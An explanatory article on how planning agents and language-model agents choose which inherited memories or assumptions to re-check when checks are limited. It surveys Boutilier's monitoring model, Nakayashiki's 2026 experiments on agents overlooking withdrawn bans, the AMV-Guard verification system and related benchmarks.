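Some failures also repair themselves. A traffic jam on a road the driver will reach in four hours may have cleared by then, so an early report is less useful. In one of Boutilier's test problems, a working condition fails with probability 0.05 at each step and a failed one recovers with probability 0.1. Without checks, the chance that the condition is in a failed state levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1), or one third, instead of rising towards certainty.

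Checks can be wrong too. Suppose 1% of conditions have failed, and a check misses 30% of failures and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound conditions. After an alarm, the probability of a real failure is

(0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.07.

A second, independent check may then be better than abandoning the plan.

### Approximating the best schedule of checks

To account for all of this, Boutilier treats monitoring as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing a series of actions when the true state of the world is hidden. The agent keeps a probability for each condition. At every step, it decides which conditions to check, updates the probabilities, and then decides whether to continue or abandon the plan.

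The exact solution is practical only for tiny plans. With n conditions, there are 2^n possible states and up to 2^n sets of conditions to check. One three-step plan took 2.7 hours to solve on a computer of the time, and Boutilier stopped the calculation for another after 21 hours.

His approximation solves a separate two-state problem for each condition, assuming that no other condition can fail. While carrying out the plan, the agent checks every condition whose solution prescribes a check, and it abandons the plan if any solution prescribes abandoning it. The approximation took about six seconds for the first three-step plan and about four hours for a plan with 400 steps.

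Boutilier could measure the approximation's quality only on the plan he had solved exactly. Across 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities, the outcome was on average within 5% of the best possible, and at worst 17% below it. When every condition was at least 90% likely to hold, all decisions were optimal.

The simple combination can be too optimistic when several conditions are slightly doubtful, because each may be likely enough on its own to justify continuing even though they are unlikely to all hold. Boutilier's second version corrects for this by working backwards from the last step and lowering the value of continuing to reflect later risks. On a five-step plan, this improved the outcome by nearly 11% on average when each condition was about 80% to 90% likely to hold.

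The method also assumes that conditions fail independently. If another company buys A, it may raise the price and end the agreement in the same month, so news of the purchase should make the agent doubt both assumptions. Boutilier suggests extending the model with Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on each other.

An agent using this model needs to know how likely each condition is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, how good the alternatives are, and how accurate the checks are. A language model agent that inherits a one-line note has none of these figures, so it has to judge from the text which checks are worth making.

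### What agents check when they can't check everything

Nakayashiki's August 2026 study measured how language models choose which assumptions to re-check. An agent works for an invented software company and inherits six one-line memories, each linked to an archived record. On day 76, a competitor has cut its prices and new customers are using the product less. The agent asks to see the records for up to two memories and says which of five actions it intends to take. On day 79, the competitor cuts prices again, and the agent must decide without any further checks.

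One memory contains the ban on targeted discounts, which had won new customers but hurt retention. In half of the episodes, a record from day 68 withdraws the ban because the drop in retention was a measurement error. The same record approves discounts as a response to price competition. An agent that asks for the source of this memory receives both the record of the ban and the record that withdraws it.

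Nakayashiki ran 1,800 episodes with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. In the 900 episodes where a memory stated a ban, the agents asked for the record behind it only 20.1% of the time. Choosing two memories at random would have included that one 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the memory, the agents asked for that memory's record in 66.9% of episodes. Stating the ban clearly therefore made agents less likely to check it.

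In 150 episodes, a later record had withdrawn the ban and the agents' own choice of checks stood. The final decision still followed the ban in 116 of these (77.3%). In all 32 episodes where the agent asked for the newer record, it acted on it and chose the discount. Agents chose the discount in only 2 of the other 118.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the record behind the ban. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150, a gain of 74.0 percentage points. When the ban was still valid, the change barely affected decisions. Repeats with new wording, a second scenario and ten more models gave gains between 61.3 and 88.7 points. The lowest gain came from a text with contradictory deadlines, and correcting the text raised it to 73.3 points.

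In the second scenario, a cheap supplier that had missed its delivery targets later became reliable. The supplier had actually changed, whereas the evidence against the discount had been wrong from the start. Agents followed the outdated memory about equally often in both cases.

The gain of 74 points shows how much harm a better choice of check could prevent in this setting, but it is not a realistic estimate for an agent in practice, because Nakayashiki knew which memory was stale. The other memories in the main experiment were sound, so skipping a check on one of them did no harm. In a real memory store, the skipped check might have caught another error.

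The agents also had to choose their checks before the second price cut made the discount tempting. On day 76, none of the agents facing the withdrawn ban intended to use the discount, so the ban may have seemed irrelevant. An agent that could check again on day 79 might do better. But the agents already knew about the first price cut, and checking the ban could have changed their plan then. They mostly checked the records behind actions they favoured, like a planner that monitors its chosen plan but not the alternatives it rejected.

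Models differed greatly in what they chose to check. In the main run, Claude Opus 5 never asked for the record behind the withdrawn ban when it chose its own checks, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to ask for it in only 24% of episodes. In the corrected version of the supplier scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 always checked the outdated memory, although it had never done so in the main run.

### More checks, dates and a one-sentence rule

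A larger verification budget reduced the problem. In a further experiment, Nakayashiki varied the number of checks:

| Checks allowed | Agent checked the ban | Expected from a random choice | Gain from redirecting one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | (not tested) |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

With four checks, agents reached the ban more often than they would have by choosing at random. They do check prohibitions, but give them low priority. An agent that inherits hundreds of instructions can check only a small share of them, so it will probably leave the prohibitions unchecked.

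Another experiment added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six memories had newer records, but only the newer record about the ban contradicted the memory. The share of agents that checked the withdrawn ban was 19.3% without dates and 15.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share that checked a memory about simplifying sign-up rose from 61.3% to 77.3%. Agents can tell from a date that a source has changed, but not whether the change matters for the decision.

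Dates may still be useful despite this result. The prompt said the archive would return the "original" record, so an agent that took this literally had no reason to expect anything newer. Dates had a much stronger effect in Hu and Ramachandran's test, where the model could already see both versions and had to choose between them.

Agents did far better when a single sentence told them to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the possible actions. Nakayashiki tested this sentence with six memories, three of which stated limits. When agents could make two checks, the sentence raised the share that looked at the outdated ban from 10.0% to 99.7%. When a later record had withdrawn the ban, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories made no difference, but Nakayashiki tried it only with one check.

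The rule directs attention to prohibitions in general, not specifically to stale ones. An agent that followed it and checked two of the three limits at random would have checked the outdated ban two thirds of the time. With only one check, agents that followed the rule checked the outdated ban in 43.7% of episodes, not far above the 33.3% expected from a random choice among the limits. If a file contained 20 relevant prohibitions, two random checks would find a particular one only 10% of the time. In this scenario the outdated ban also concerned the most tempting action, which probably made it stand out. Even so, adding the sentence is an easy way to counter a specific bias.

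### Pointers and criteria

*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki's September follow-up, tested other ways of directing the check. It covers sixteen studies, most of which allow one check. In the main scenario, the memory about the discount now mentions only the benefits, but the memory's source record still contains the ban.

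One study supports the idea that agents check whatever their current plan depends on. The prompt described two plans, and a one-letter field showed which was active. Agents checked the discount memory in 88.0% of episodes when the plan to offer discounts was active, and in 10.0% when the other plan was.

Other studies added an instruction to the inherited notes about which record to verify first. A pointer gave only the record's name, "memory_73". A criterion described it as a record that could invalidate a direction the agent was not currently planning to take. Both identified the same memory, but models responded differently. The last column comes from later runs:

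| Model | No instruction | Pointer | Criterion | Criterion followed by pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

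Across the six models in the first comparison, the criterion beat the pointer by 35.0 points. On nine other models, the difference was 7.2 points and could have been due to chance. The strangest result, in the last column, is that Claude Opus 5 always followed one criterion but almost never followed it once the record's name was added.

A possible explanation is that some Claude models distrust unexplained instructions in inherited notes. When Nakayashiki added a line saying that the operator had set the instruction, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 checked the record in every episode, even with the pointer attached. But the line also repeated the instruction and made it more prominent, so the experiment doesn't isolate trust as the cause. Small changes in wording also affected compliance. Opus 5 followed the original criterion in all 40 episodes but one close paraphrase in only 7.

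Getting an agent to check the right record is useful only if its decision improves. In another study, agents received the record they asked for before deciding. When a later record had withdrawn the ban, the criterion raised the share of correct decisions by 100.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 but lowered it by 32.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. In this run, Fable 5.1 checked the discount in 12 of 25 episodes without an instruction and in only 2 of 25 with the criterion. Fewer checks would explain the worse decisions, although Nakayashiki doesn't claim to have shown this.

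Fable 5.1 does follow the criterion in some scenarios. When Nakayashiki had other models generate 72 new ones, Fable 5.1 followed the criterion in 285 of 288 episodes and Opus 5 in 286. As before, adding the pointer reduced these numbers, to 48 for Fable 5.1 and 167 for Opus 5. Haiku 4.5 now favored the pointer, following the criterion 61.1 percentage points less often. The generated scenarios measured only which record the models requested, not what they decided.

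Both sets of studies come from one author, who wrote the main scenarios, and most of the results depend on the discount story. The two papers include many repeats, and the finding that agents tend to overlook a stated ban when checks are scarce held across sixteen models. The remedies are less reliable, so a developer who wants to use one should test its exact wording on the model that will read it, and measure the model's decisions as well as its checks.

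The studies don't show how often agents inherit a ban that someone has since withdrawn. If bans are rarely withdrawn, ignoring their source may be sensible. Suppose following a withdrawn ban cost $500. By Boutilier's formula, checking a typical ban would be worth $10 if 2% of bans had been withdrawn, and $150 if 30% had. An organisation could estimate its own rate by checking a random sample of its recorded rules.

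### Checking more when more is at stake

The value of a check also depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent might reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A score based only on the memory can't separate the two cases, because the memory is the same in both.

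They show that, as the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check. To see how, suppose that there is a 28% chance the address is wrong. A check costs $2 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, and declining the delivery costs $20. These are the expected costs if the agent chooses as well as it can after the check:

| Loss if the parcel goes astray | Act now | Check first | Decline now |
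|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **$2.80** | $4.80 | $20.00 |
| $500 | $140.00 | **$15.04** | $20.00 |
| $1,000 | $280.00 | $22.00 | **$20.00** |

For the $1,000 parcel, even if the check confirms the address, there is still a 2% chance that the address is wrong, so the expected loss from sending the parcel is still slightly more than $20. The agent would decline whatever the check showed, so spending $2 on it would be a waste. If the check were perfect, the agent would check first here too.

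For the same reason, a program mustn't score checks by how much they reduce the average risk of one fixed action. A check is valuable only because the agent might act differently after seeing the result. If the action is fixed, good news lowers the estimated risk and bad news raises it, but the average over all possible results stays the same, so the program would never run a check.

Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-Guard, applies this before each action that has lasting effects. It uses a language model and a set of rules about the tools to list the premises behind the action. A statistical model then uses features such as each premise's age and source to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. AMV-Guard picks the check with the greatest net value, updates its estimates and repeats. Finally, it lets the action go ahead, declines it, or sends it back to the agent for a new plan.

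Sometimes an agent needs the results of two checks before it can act, so neither check is worth running alone. AMV-Guard therefore evaluates pairs of checks when no single check is worth running. In one configuration, this raised the share of safe actions it carried out from 17.0% to 100%.

The main test used simulated phone tasks in which the researchers had changed facts behind the agent's back. Harmful actions in the table exclude cases in which the agent had misunderstood the task from the start:

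| Method | Harmful actions | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed | Cases in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0.00 | 68.2% | 100.0% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| AMV with a fixed choice of checks | 0.0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0.0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less than the fixed version's, and the two did equally well at avoiding harmful actions. Checking every premise was less safe, presumably because some premises could not be checked, some checks gave wrong answers, and that method lacked AMV-Guard's rule for declining. When the agent's misunderstandings are included, 7.0% of cases with AMV-Guard still ended in harm.

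Two thirds of the proposed actions in this test would have been harmful without a check, which is far more than most agents are likely to face. In a second environment, where 19.0% would have been harmful, a reduced version of AMV-Guard cut harmful actions to 7.9%. But it completed only 28.0% of tasks, compared with 35.5% for an agent that always acted. Someone also has to specify how serious each kind of mistake is, and the system can't check a premise that nobody has listed.

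Sometimes the best way to check an assumption is to ask the user. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), by Li, Yao and Zheng, presents a benchmark of 140 main scenarios, which Nakayashiki calls the Memory Commitment Benchmark. It tests whether a model correctly chooses to keep a piece of information as a lasting memory, use it only once, verify it against an outside source, or ask the user to clarify it. An outside source can settle whether the agreement is still in force, but only a person can say whether "use the cheapest service" was a standing preference or a request for one batch.

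One version of the test requires a tool call instead of a label. This matters because, according to Nakayashiki's summary, what models said they would do differed from what they did. Examples and written policies made the models verify more often.

*SafeCommit* (2026), by Akewar and Ranjan, proposes a stricter rule than weighing costs. An agent may act only if the action is safe in every situation it considers plausible. Otherwise it looks for evidence about the situations in which the action would be unsafe, or takes a cautious alternative. For service A, the agent would not upload a page while it was still plausible that the agreement had lapsed, however small the expected loss. The rule suits legal limits better than prices, since a small overpayment rarely justifies stopping work. It guarantees safety only in the situations the agent considers, so a court ruling that nobody had thought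 to include could still make the upload unlawful.
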